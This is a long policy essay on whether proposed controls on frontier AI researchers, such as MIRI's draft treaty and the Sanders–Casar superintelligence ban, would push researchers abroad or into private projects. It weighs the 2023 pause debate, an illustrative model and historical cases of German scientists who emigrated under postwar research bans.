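# Would Controls on AI Researchers Drive Them Abroad or into Private Projects?

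## The controls proposed for AI researchers and the ways of leaving

Controls on AI researchers are rules that would register the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence, limit their travel or restrict where they may work. Some proposals to halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) or reserve it for a single official project include such controls. Critics reply that the best researchers would leave and continue their work in a country that had stayed out of the arrangement or in a private project hidden from its inspectors.

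The objection matters because agreements or laws under which states ban or monopolise frontier AI are unlikely to cover the whole world when they start. If every country joined and enforced the rules, a researcher who emigrated would only face another ban. The fullest proposal so far begins with two countries and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a complete treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the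 nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Experienced people who moved from the leading developers to those behind them could shorten both intervals.

Most plans to restrain AI start with compute, the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the processing done on them. Chips are physical objects with few suppliers, and inspectors can count them. Know-how is harder to track. Some of it is in published papers, but much of it is in the memory of people who have trained large models and know which methods failed, and they take it with them when they move abroad.

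Limits on chips also become less effective if research continues. Scher and colleagues work from a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. A single invention can save as much computation as several ordinary improvements. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, a step its drafters call controversial and "normally a bad idea".

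### The MIRI draft

Article VIII of the draft defines Restricted Research as work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the checks on compliance. This includes better methods for training general-purpose models, techniques for spreading a training run across many sites outside monitored facilities, advances in chip manufacture, and more efficient chip designs. Work on a particular application, such as a model that reads medical scans, remains unrestricted.

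A Research Controls division inside the coalition's technical body then sorts each restricted activity into one of two classes: Controlled Research, which may continue under monitoring and review, and Banned Research, which each member state must prevent "by any entity within its jurisdiction". Whether the ban covers a citizen who has moved abroad depends on how far each country claims jurisdiction over its nationals overseas. The division may also change the boundaries of these classes later, so researchers whose work is lawful now have no assurance that it will remain so.

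Paragraph 4 of the article is aimed most directly at research that relocates. Member states must not assist, encourage or share Banned Research, and assistance includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The ban on assistance has no geographical limit, so it covers help to a laboratory in a state that has not joined the regime. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that tries to evade the rules by hiring a person in a second country to remotely operate chips in a third. Under paragraph 4, each of the three governments, if it is a member, is responsible for its own part of the arrangement.

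The drafters cite American nuclear law as precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private scientist, unless the government releases it. The courts have not settled whether this is compatible with the constitutional protection of speech. A 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* might have brought the question to the Supreme Court, but the government dropped the case.

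Article IX covers compliance checks. Each state would have a domestic agency keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what is restricted and punish those who break the rules. The draft also lists optional international measures. The United States and China could interview researchers, so an engineer in California might answer questions from Chinese officials, perhaps with an American official in the room. The coalition could monitor researchers' employment status and place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, including former AI laboratories. The interviews and monitoring would apply both to people who used to work on restricted topics and to people now in adjacent areas, so changing jobs would not end the scrutiny.

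The draft lets each state set its own penalties, provided they are proportionate and strong enough to deter. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that the penalties may need to be severe, and in a footnote they raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also suggest incentives, modelled on a programme for Soviet weapons scientists, for experts whom the halt puts out of work.

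Neither article requires a researcher to ask permission before travelling or emigrating. Article X bars states from retaliating against whistleblowers, including by restricting their movement, and has member states offer them asylum. The draft provides for visa bans, but MIRI's *Summary* lists them among the measures that members may take against a state or group trying to build superintelligence.

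The version of the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further. Its *Article IX* provides for monitoring the "employment status and whereabouts" of researchers. This falls well short of forbidding them to leave, but it is hard to see why anyone would track their location without intending to act if they moved to the wrong country. *Article VIII* covers all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, while the November draft restricts such work only if it would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The book's version therefore gives more researchers a reason to consider leaving.

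Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors credited on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, to get 2,708, then rounded up generously because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little detail to count. They believe that a much smaller group, in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who led Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, though only a few thousand of those may be crucial researchers.

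The drafters find these numbers encouraging, since a state can keep track of a few thousand people. But small numbers also make each departure matter more. If three hundred people are critical and thirty leave, the state loses a tenth of them, and those thirty may be enough to start a project abroad.

A national ban can reach individuals without any of these controls. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no "person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence, and a person who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The sponsors' summary mentions no register of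 researchers, travel limits or employment rules. The bill's licensing requirement applies to firms, and Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that companies building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, but until other countries agreed, they would all be non-participating states. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

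### Registration, travel limits and employment restrictions

Registration means an official list of the people concerned and a duty to keep it current. Article IX of the MIRI draft does not explicitly require a register, but an agency cannot follow the employment of several thousand people without something equivalent. A register alone does not stop anyone, but with one the authorities know whom to interview and can notice when someone with rare skills has no visible job.

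Travel limits range from a duty to report trips abroad to full exit controls, under which researchers need official permission to leave the country or officials can forbid a trip. China already requires some of its AI specialists to get such permission. Travel limits do not affect what researchers send over the internet.

Employment restrictions limit whom a person may work for and on what. A mild example is the "deemed export" rule in American export law, which requires an American company to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign national, even one who works in the same building. A harsher rule might bar anyone who had worked on frontier models from joining a foreign laboratory for five years. The MIRI draft gets some of the same effect by banning the work without restricting the choice of employer.

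### What a researcher might do in response

Talent flight occurs when controls lead researchers to move their work out of the regime's reach. Brain drain is an older, broader term for the net emigration of skilled people from a country, whatever the cause. A country can suffer either without the other, and people arguing about AI controls are mistaken when they count every departure as a gain for a rival.

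Emigration is the response critics usually have in mind, but it strengthens an outside project only if the researcher settles in a non-participating state and joins an organisation there that does frontier work and has the compute for it. A move between two participating states changes little. A specialist who moves to a non-participating state and takes a job in a bank adds to the brain drain but does not strengthen an outside project.

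A researcher can work remotely for a foreign employer, sending ideas or code to a laboratory abroad without leaving the country. Exit controls would not stop this. The do-not-assist obligation formally covers remote work, but if both the employer and the chips are in non-participating states, only the researcher's own government has a duty to stop it. That government has to find work being done in a private home. Employment monitoring would detect an open contract but might well miss a payment routed through a consultancy.

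An unsanctioned private project at home also does not show up in emigration figures, because its researchers stay in the regime's territory while working outside its supervision. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any project with many researchers and AI chips. They are less confident about small ones. A group pursuing an alternative to current machine learning might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. To detect such a group, the draft relies on interviews and on whistleblowers within it. Secrecy also prevents the people involved from publishing, recruiting openly or renting a large data centre.

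Researchers may also leave before the controls take effect. A treaty takes time to negotiate, and MIRI proposes a gradual path in which the two governments would begin with domestic tracking of hardware and research, then jointly test verification, and only later agree on binding restrictions. Researchers who expected the restrictions to affect them would have ample warning and could settle abroad while it was still lawful and easy. Monitoring them under Article IX would then depend on the cooperation of the host country, which a non-participating state has no obligation to give. Early departures would also distort a comparison of emigration before and after the rules took effect, because they would be counted in the "before" figure and the controls would appear to have driven away fewer researchers than they did.

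Other people never move to a participating state at all. A doctoral student in a non-participating state who would have moved to California may decide against it once a career there involves interviews with foreign officials and a risk of prison. If the student joins a frontier laboratory at home, that laboratory gains as much as it would from an emigrant of the same ability. Neither exit controls nor counts of departures would cover this student.

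A researcher who quits the field altogether for medical imaging, teaching or finance contributes nothing to a project outside the regime. If the aim is a halt, this is close to the result the drafters want, and Article VIII makes room for it by encouraging work on specific applications. If the regime instead concentrated frontier AI in one official project, such departures would make that project harder to staff, because it would have to recruit from the same few thousand people.

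Some researchers would not see a ban as a reason to leave. Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). People with such views seem more likely to stay or change fields than to join a laboratory set up to escape the rules. Because of this selection effect, a project abroad could end up with a small staff, mostly researchers who think the danger is exaggerated.

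## The argument that controls drive researchers out, and the replies

The objection that controls drive researchers out relies on five claims: controls make staying less attractive, someone outside the regime offers an alternative, some researchers accept it, those who leave return to frontier work, and even a few such people are enough to matter. If any of these claims is false, the objection fails or is much weaker.

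Controls would make staying worse for many researchers. An engineer who has spent ten years learning to train large models and is then barred from training them loses much of the market value of that knowledge, even before any official asks for an interview. But the decision to leave depends on how leaving compares with staying, and governments can influence both. They can make staying more attractive by paying researchers to do other research, and deter them from leaving with criminal penalties that apply abroad.

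The appeal of the outside offer depends on which countries have joined. If the United States alone banned frontier work, its researchers could apply to established laboratories in China or Europe. Under the MIRI draft, China would be part of the regime, so the offer would have to come from a smaller country, probably with few new chips, whose government was willing to anger both the United States and China.

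The other claims are harder to judge in the abstract. People turn down better jobs abroad because of a partner's career or a child's school, and some researchers would turn them down because they agreed with the ban. Those who left might not find enough chips to work with. A few arrivals would matter most to a laboratory that had money and hardware but lacked their know-how.

Some research would almost certainly escape the controls, as happens with most prohibitions. But to conclude that the controls would be worse than having none, critics have to show that a large amount of research would escape, or that the work done outside the controls would be unusually dangerous.

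### Belrose's version

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose defended the stronger conclusion in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She was then head of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, at the research group EleutherAI. She thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, so she assumed that some countries would pause and others would not.

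Under those conditions she predicted a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to laboratories headquartered outside the pausing countries. Many could stay in the West and work remotely. She also expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the pausing countries and train their models on hardware abroad. Governments outside the pause would encourage AI investment and try to get ahead.

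The pauses that participants discussed were mostly limits on training, which governments would enforce by monitoring chips. Belrose's brain drain therefore follows from the ban on the work itself, and it could happen even if no government restricted researchers. If governments also imposed controls on researchers, compulsory interviews might drive more people out, while an exit ban would keep some in.

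She expected the least cautious to go first, since they would see only the drawbacks of a ban. This selection effect could make an outside project more dangerous than its size suggests. Suppose a fifth of a laboratory's staff dismiss the risk, and only they leave. The rest of the staff took it seriously, and some of them ran the safety tests or could object to a release. In the new laboratory nobody would be inclined to do either, and the regime's inspectors could not get in. MIRI fears the same pattern among states, with the cautious ones slowing down while the reckless ones race ahead.

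Still, a careless team is dangerous only if it has the means to build something dangerous. Attitudes to risk are also only one influence on who leaves. A researcher who returns to a non-participating state to look after elderly parents may be as worried about AI as anyone. Belrose gave no data on whether the people who worry least are also the most willing to move, and she acknowledged that some of her predictions were probably wrong.

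David Manheim, who argued in the debate for regulation leading to a global moratorium, objected that Belrose had assumed without argument that the work would shift elsewhere. He also complained that nobody was proposing a brief pause in a few countries. Belrose replied, correctly, that calling a measure a stopgap does not ensure that a global agreement will follow. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), agreed with Manheim that a pause should rest on a multilateral agreement covering countries and international corporations. Such an agreement would remove many of the outside offers, but only if the countries and companies signed it.

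Another commenter on Belrose's essay saw a tension between her predictions that companies would relocate and that pausing countries would be tempted to go to war over AI. Companies can relocate fairly easily if governments treat AI as an ordinary regulated industry. But if the United States or China took AI seriously enough to consider war, countries under their influence would hardly dare to host the relocated laboratories. This argument seems persuasive for small host countries, but much less so if one of the great powers does not join the pause.

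The participants also disagreed about precedents. Gerald Monroe argued that in the past 150 years no ban had worked against a powerful technology that quickly brought profit or military advantage. Manheim cited the bans on human cloning and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A third commenter expected a taboo to form around superintelligence and asked which countries had declined to ban cloning. If such a taboo formed, few governments would offer to host researchers, and few researchers would accept. But no country stood to gain wealth or military power by hosting cloning research. Manheim later wrote that Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

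Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the effect depends on how strict the pause is. If powerful AI would arrive with a training run of 10^30 operations, he wrote, a ceiling of 10^23 would cause several of the problems Belrose described, but a ceiling of 10^28 probably would not, because developers could still do most of their work legally. He estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 is a twentieth of that, and the draft also restricts research, so it gives ambitious researchers about as much reason to leave as any proposal could.

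### What MIRI concedes and what it would do

In an essay on non-participating states, written after the November 2025 draft, MIRI accepts much of the critics' case. Monitoring such states costs members money, members could secretly move research to them, and their engineers could keep improving chips and algorithms. MIRI writes that talent flight "exacerbates all these other problems", because even a handful of researchers who relocated would give an outside programme disproportionate help. MIRI also thinks member governments would be right to worry about losing their own experts, which could make hesitant governments slower to sign.

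MIRI disagrees with the critics about what the emigrants could achieve. The coalition would deny non-members AI chips and the machines that make them, and existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Better algorithms could in theory make up for the lack of chips, but MIRI expects that this would take a state with little compute many years. The coalition would also try to recruit the host countries, which would leave researchers fewer places to go. It would offer members access to its computing clusters and ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out.

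MIRI also proposes four remedies aimed at the researchers. One is to have the do-not-assist obligation "travel with people and organizations", so that an American who moved to a non-participating state would still break American law by working on Banned Research there. This would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to come home or had property in the United States, but much less to a foreign national who had worked in California and then went home to a country outside the regime. The United States could make continued compliance a condition of the original visa, but it would have little means of enforcing the condition after the person had left for good. It would also have to find out what the person was doing inside a laboratory that its inspectors could not enter.

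MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they cross the coalition's red lines, even after moving to a non-participating state. But a government that refused the treaty may well refuse extradition too, in which case the researchers would be at risk only when they travelled. A researcher wanted in thirty countries could not safely change planes or visit relatives in any of them. Most people would find that a serious loss, and it would grow as more countries joined. However, the threat of arrest would also prevent researchers who regretted the move from returning safely. Amnesty for people who came back and reported what they had seen would help, and the draft's asylum for whistleblowers would provide some of that protection.

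Discouraging travel looks like the weakest remedy. MIRI would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting "rogue states" and points out that the US government already does this with employees of important scientific research offices. An employer can discipline or dismiss its staff, but not someone who has resigned to take a job abroad. Such advice might prevent a researcher from giving away know-how on a conference trip, but it would hardly stop one who had decided to emigrate.

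Finally, the coalition would fund placements in safer research for former AI developers. This is the only one of the four measures that makes staying more attractive, and MIRI adds that it would raise the amount an outside employer had to pay. MIRI names no sum, but at an assumed $2 million per person per year, 500 placements would cost $1 billion a year, which large governments could afford. It would be harder to get the right people to accept. People who worry about AI would welcome paid safety work, but few of them would have joined an outlaw laboratory anyway. The researchers Belrose had in mind want to build frontier models, and a generous salary for doing something else may not satisfy them. Governments have some experience with this approach, because they offered paid alternatives to Soviet weapons scientists after 1991.

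MIRI would support these measures with interviews and with auditors inside selected organisations, to deter secret relocation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper that builds on the MIRI draft, examines how an international authority could check compliance with research limits. It leaves open which research should be restricted, which a researcher deciding whether to stay would want to know.

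Inspection is of little use against people who leave openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, and a well-known scientist who announces a new post in a non-participating state is not hiding the move. The coalition cannot easily retrieve the scientist, but it can put pressure on the host state, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If everything else fails, MIRI would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities where the work goes on.

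### Whether enforcement would need oppressive powers

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) lists questions that the policy writer Dean Ball put in March 2026 to people who want to pause or stop AI. He asked whether an agreement between the United States and China would mean revoking the passports of American AI researchers and semiconductor engineers and, if not, how the two countries would keep them from joining ventures elsewhere. He also asked whether Washington would need capital controls to stop investors from funding laboratories in third countries. He observed that both measures are common in autocracies, and asked whether the answer was a global agreement, or at least one covering every country able to host large data centres.

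MIRI would discourage researchers from emigrating but would not take away their passports. Discouragement would probably achieve little, though, and a government that shared MIRI's view of the danger would be under constant pressure to go further, because anyone who thinks that a few emigrants could help to end humanity must see confiscating their passports as a minor harm by comparison.

Matthew Barnett made a more general form of this objection in the 2023 debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of that debate, reports that Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either collapse or require increasingly draconian international pressure. He argued that a ban on AI can allow no exceptions, because stopping it in the United States achieves nothing if somebody can train the same model in Switzerland. He compared the problem to tax havens, which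 survive because they profit from being havens, and he thought the profit from hosting AI would be far larger. Chips and methods also keep improving, so the authorities would have to watch more people and machines each year. Barnett doubted that governments could keep this up for decades without a global police state, though he was willing to consider a licensing system.

Belrose shared this fear, and estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance that a global pause would lead to tyranny if it were successfully enforced. She put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI at 1 to 2 per cent. On those estimates, a pause would do more harm than good even if no researchers emigrated.

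Manheim replied that Belrose's estimate covered very different arrangements, from an international body with military powers that would shut down chip production to an ordinary treaty with inspections. He said such treaties had mostly kept nuclear weapons contained, and no world dictatorship had followed. Belrose answered that she gave the ordinary treaty some weight but thought enforcement would very likely need global governance.

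Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly. He argued that global treaties fail because governments do not sign them or because the treaties do not work, and that the public would turn against an AI ban once it interfered with laptops and gaming computers. He is probably right about dictatorship, but public opposition would not protect a few hundred specialists from passport controls, because those controls would inconvenience hardly any voters. Oppressive treatment of a small profession seems a much more realistic danger than a world police state.

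Barnett's claim that a ban can allow no exceptions also depends on how long the ban is meant to last. A permanent ban fails as soon as one project succeeds anywhere, but a ban meant to buy ten years can still work if an outside project would need fifteen. According to Alexander, most participants in the debate expected any pause to be temporary. Scher and colleagues, however, intend their agreement to last as long as AI development remains catastrophically dangerous, so Barnett's objection is stronger against it than against a pause of fixed length.

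Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who opposes a pause now but wants the means for one to be ready, argued in *AI 161 Part 2* that governments could verify a great deal "without major intrusions on other freedoms" because the AI supply chain is complex, expensive and visible. That description fits chips and data centres well, but not the knowledge that researchers carry in their memory.

In the same post Mowshowitz gave a reason to be wary of exit controls. China had obstructed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, and he thought every ambitious Chinese founder should now consider building a company somewhere else, where success would not stop them from leaving. By the same logic, American passport controls might keep current researchers in the country but discourage future ones.

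### An illustrative calculation

A small model with invented numbers shows which of the five claims matters most. Suppose that 500 researchers are critical to frontier AI, and that 2 per cent of them would leave the regime's territory each year without controls. Controls raise this to 6 per cent, so 30 leave instead of 10. Half of the extra 20 resume frontier work. For want of compute, each of them achieves a tenth of what he or she achieved before. In symbols, with N researchers, departure rates d₀ and d₁ before and after the controls, a share s who resume and a relative output q:

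extra outside work = N × (d₁ − d₀) × s × q = 500 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1

Each year's extra departures therefore add the equivalent of one full-time frontier researcher outside the regime. The table shows the result of changing each number while keeping the others the same.

| Quantity | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical researchers (500) | 150 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 2 |
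| Yearly departures under controls (6%) | 3% | 0.25 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Share who resume frontier work (50%) | 10% | 0.2 | 100% | 2 |
| Output compared with before (10%) | 1% | 0.1 | 100% | 10 |

The result is proportional to the number of critical researchers, the gap between the two departure rates, the share of emigrants who resume work and the output of those who do. Output matters most because it has by far the widest plausible range, so the compute available to emigrants matters more than how many of them leave. A host with plenty of chips could raise each emigrant's output tenfold, whereas the share who resume work can at most double from its starting value. To match that tenfold increase through departures alone, 42 per cent of the critical researchers would have to leave every year.

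Over ten years, departures at these rates would put about seven extra researcher-equivalents outside the regime if nobody replaced the people who left. Newcomers may also teach their new colleagues. Suppose the ten who resume work in the first year join a local team of 200 that is just as short of chips and so does the work of 20. If their know-how makes that team a quarter more productive, they add another five researcher-equivalents, far more than they contribute through their own work. This is the best argument for MIRI's view that a few people matter disproportionately, but this gain would also shrink if chips became scarcer.

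If the regime is a halt, it causes this leak but also stops the work of hundreds of people. On the central numbers, a unit of work outside would have to be several hundred times as dangerous as a unit inside to cancel the benefit. The selection effect makes outside work more dangerous, but a difference that large would be surprising. The comparison would not reassure MIRI much, since it believes that one success anywhere is fatal. Its main concern would be how much sooner the outside project would finish. If that project already had the equivalent of 100 researchers, and progress were proportional to effort, one more would speed it up by about 1 per cent.

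The model so far counts only the extra departures. Penalties that follow researchers abroad would also apply to the ten who would have left anyway, five of whom would have continued frontier work. If the risk of arrest cut the share who resume frontier work from a half to a sixth, five of the 30 who now left would do so, the same number as without controls. If the share fell below a sixth, outside projects would have fewer recruits than without controls, even though emigration had tripled.

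## German and Chinese scientists who left under research bans and security controls

No government has yet registered AI researchers to halt their field, so the nearest evidence comes from other sciences. The closest parallel is occupied Germany, where in 1946 four foreign powers banned whole areas of research, registered the researchers and decided who could leave.

### The ban on German research after 1945

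The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed Germany jointly through the Allied Control Council. On 29 April 1946 the Council enacted Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, which banned applied research on anything mainly military and on a list of named subjects. The list began with applied nuclear physics, followed by aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rockets, jet propulsion, gas turbines and shipbuilding. Work on a second list of subjects required written permission from the military commander of the zone. Most fundamental research stayed legal, unless it needed installations so large or specialised that they would also be valuable for weapons work. A limit on compute similarly restricts large machines without stopping people from working on ideas.

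Only authorised institutes could do research. Every four months, the Control Council required them to submit a technical report with enough data for a competent outsider to verify the results. The report had to list every problem under study, its possible uses, the source and amount of funding, and the person in charge. Institutes also had to register all their research and technical staff. Earlier weapons work was not in itself grounds for dismissal, but senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis lost their posts. The Control Council set penalties ranging from prison to hard labour and, in serious cases, death. MIRI's draft treaty proposes a broadly similar system for AI, though the Control Council's punishments were much harsher.

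Many institutes filed the required reports. The CIA's *RESEARCH ESTABLISHMENTS*, a notice about documents in the agency's library, describes a complete set of those submitted by institutes in the American zone between 1946 and 1948. The reports do not cover work that people kept secret.

None of the law's eleven articles restricts travel. The occupying powers controlled departures separately, through exit visas, and at least once they kept a scientist from leaving this way. In 1946 the Argentine navy wanted a scientist of Nobel rank to set up a radio institute. Comastri (2009), in *Científicos alemanes en la Argentina peronista*, recounts that several American specialists declined and that Werner Heisenberg then accepted. Heisenberg had won the Nobel Prize for his work on quantum mechanics and had led one of Germany's wartime atomic projects. The Allies refused him a visa, and the plan collapsed.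 He was easy to stop because he was world-famous and the authorities who issued the visas knew who he was.

The powers that restricted German research were also hiring German scientists. According to Physics Today's *physicists as reparations*, American newspapers reported the arrival of groups of German specialists by November 1945, five months before the Control Council passed its law. In October 1946 the Soviet Union deported about 2,000 more specialists to work in Soviet factories and laboratories. Between 1949 and 1966, about 1,800 German scientists and 4,200 technicians moved to the United States. For a German rocket engineer, the best outside offer usually came from one of the governments that had banned his work at home. Members of an AI control regime could poach each other's researchers in the same way, especially if one member ran an official project and the others had agreed to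 shut theirs down.

An earlier ban had sent German arms work abroad. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to have submarines, tanks or an air force. It also obliged the government to stop Germans from leaving to join or train foreign forces, but it did not mention engineers who designed weapons for foreign customers. In 1922 German shipyards opened a design office in The Hague, and the submarines it designed for Finland and Spain became models for the German boats of the 1930s. The German army tested aircraft and tanks at secret bases in the Soviet Union. Most of these people were working for German employers with their government's covert support, so Versailles is a better precedent for a state secretly violating a treaty than for researchers moving abroad to escape one.

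### Kurt Tank in Argentina and India

Kurt Tank worked under both bans. As a student in Berlin in the early 1920s, he helped found a gliding club that kept aircraft design going at his university despite the Versailles treaty. By 1945 he was head of design at the aircraft maker Focke-Wulf and had created the Fw 190, one of Germany's best fighters. American troops who captured his offices at Bad Eilsen found him still at work there with about 2,000 engineers. The British turned him down because they could not see how to fit him into an existing team. He also negotiated with the Soviet Union and Nationalist China before accepting an offer from Argentina.

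*¿Por qué el Pulqui II no llegó a la serie?* (Artopoulos, 2007) tells the Argentine part of the story, partly from interviews with engineers who were there. In 1947 Tank arrived under a false name at the state aircraft institute in Córdoba. The occupiers had failed to stop him from leaving or from taking microfilms of the entire design of the Ta 183, an unfinished German jet fighter.

At the institute he met two young Argentines, Norberto Morchio and Humberto Ricciardi, who had designed their own jet fighter. It had swept-back wings, which let an aircraft fly close to the speed of sound, and they had worked out the shape from published research, much of it German. For a while the two teams worked in parallel, both under Tank's influence, and produced almost the same aircraft. Fifteen Germans and the two Argentines then met to choose between the designs. One of the Germans calculated that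 their top speeds would differ by only about five kilometres an hour, but the German version was easier to build, so the institute adopted it with the Argentine landing gear. The central idea was already available in published research, but Tank's team brought experience of taking a design through testing and into production, which nobody in Argentina had for this kind of aircraft.

The result was called the Pulqui II, and its first powered prototype flew in 1950. Tank's own test pilot thought it one of the most dangerous aircraft he had ever flown, and that October Tank lost control while flying it and nearly died. He corrected several faults and in February 1951 performed aerobatics in it over Buenos Aires for President Juan Perón and a large crowd. But crashes later killed an air force pilot and then the test pilot. Argentine pilots came to distrust the aircraft and preferred imported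 ones, which also brought them months of paid training abroad.

Argentina built five prototypes of the aircraft but never started production. Artopoulos argues that the government gave it up to build a car industry, not because of technical faults, since the aircraft was ready for use by 1951. The country could not make jet engines or ejection seats, and it was running out of the foreign currency to buy them. Britain had supplied five engines to settle a debt, enough for prototypes but far too few for an air force. A shortage of chips could easily hold back AI researchers who moved to a small country in the same way.

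The emigrants also taught their hosts less than the previous section's illustrative calculation might suggest. In Córdoba, the two most promising local designers resigned soon after Tank took over their project, and Artopoulos found that little of the German expertise reached the remaining Argentine engineers. Comastri attributes this kind of failure to the way Argentina recruited. It hired complete foreign teams and never required them to train Argentines, so the teams took much of the know-how with them when they broke up. A better-organised host could avoid this mistake, and an AI laboratory that hired one or two people to work among its own staff would probably learn more from them than Argentina learned from Tank's whole group.

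Brazil tried to recruit the same kind of people and got far fewer. At a conference in Mexico City in March 1945, the American states had agreed to send home Germans whom they suspected of Nazi party membership or of service to the Nazi government. The agreement gave Washington a way to keep German weapons experts out of Latin America, though Washington ignored it when it wanted the experts for itself. Stanley's *Transferencia de tecnología a través de la migración científica*, whose conclusions Comastri quotes, compares the German arms engineers in Argentina and Brazil. Argentina disregarded the agreement and hired a large number of leading specialists. Brazil, a close American ally, followed it strictly and got little more than a small group around the aircraft designer Heinrich Focke. This lends some support to MIRI's plan to bring potential host countries into the coalition, but the pressure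 worked only on the government that already wanted good relations with Washington.

Argentina also judged its recruits poorly. In 1948 Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist reportedly recommended by Tank, persuaded Perón that he might be able to produce controlled nuclear fusion. Richter received a laboratory on an island in Patagonia and almost unlimited funds, and in 1951 Perón wrongly announced that he had succeeded. Comastri points out that the government consulted none of the Argentine physicists who could have assessed the plan. An AI laboratory would probably discover such a mistake sooner, because it could test a newcomer's methods on a small model within weeks.

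Tank's team dispersed after Perón fell in 1955. Löllmann, an engineer on the team, told Artopoulos that only five people, all very loyal to Tank, followed him to India. Löllmann himself chose the United States, and others had already written to their old firms in Germany about coming back. West Germany regained the right to build aircraft that same year. Once the work was legal at home again, most of the team apparently did not want to continue it in a third country.

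In India, Tank designed the HF-24 Marut, the country's first home-built jet fighter. It first flew in 1961, and the manufacturer, Hindustan Aeronautics, eventually built 147. The Marut is probably the best example in this history of what one emigrant can do for a country with little experience in his field. Development was also slow, and the first production aircraft reached the air force in 1967, more than ten years after Tank had left Argentina. The Marut was designed for supersonic flight but never exceeded the speed of sound, mainly because India could not obtain a suitable engine.

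Law No. 25 banned Tank's profession, but he might have emigrated without it. In 1946 his factories were under foreign control, the air force that had bought his aircraft no longer existed, and Germany could barely feed itself, so he would have had little work there even if aircraft research had been legal. An AI researcher in California or Beijing today has a home, a high income and a choice of other technical work, so the German experience probably exaggerates how readily AI researchers would leave.

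### The rocket engineers in Egypt

The Germans who went to Egypt around 1960 are a better match in this respect, because they left a prosperous country. In the 1954 agreements that allowed it to rearm, West Germany had promised not to manufacture long-range missiles, and it had little civilian rocket work to offer instead. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted missiles and paid well. Eugen Sänger, the director of a jet propulsion research institute in Stuttgart, advised the Egyptians on what were officially weather rockets. He withdrew in 1961 under pressure from the West German government. His colleague Wolfgang Pilz, a veteran of the German and French rocket programmes, carried on in Cairo with a team of specialists.

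In July 1962 Egypt test-fired two types of missile and paraded them through the capital. Nasser announced that they could hit any target south of Beirut, which included all of Israel, but they had no reliable guidance system and so could not have hit a chosen target. Pilz's team knew how to build engines and airframes, but guidance required other experts and precision electronics. Egypt had neither, so the programme depended on laboratories and suppliers in West Germany. That made it vulnerable, because foreign agents and the West German government could reach those suppliers much more easily than a factory outside Cairo.

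Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, tried to frighten the Germans away. Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that bought parts for the programme, disappeared in September 1962. Two months later a parcel bomb maimed Pilz's secretary, and another killed five Egyptians at the rocket factory. In February 1963 a gunman tried to shoot Hans Kleinwächter, who was working on guidance at his laboratory in the German town of Lörrach. The campaign became a public scandal in March, when Swiss police arrested two men who had threatened the daughter of Paul Goercke, an engineer in Cairo, to make him come home. The head of Mossad resigned that month, while most of the engineers were still in Egypt.

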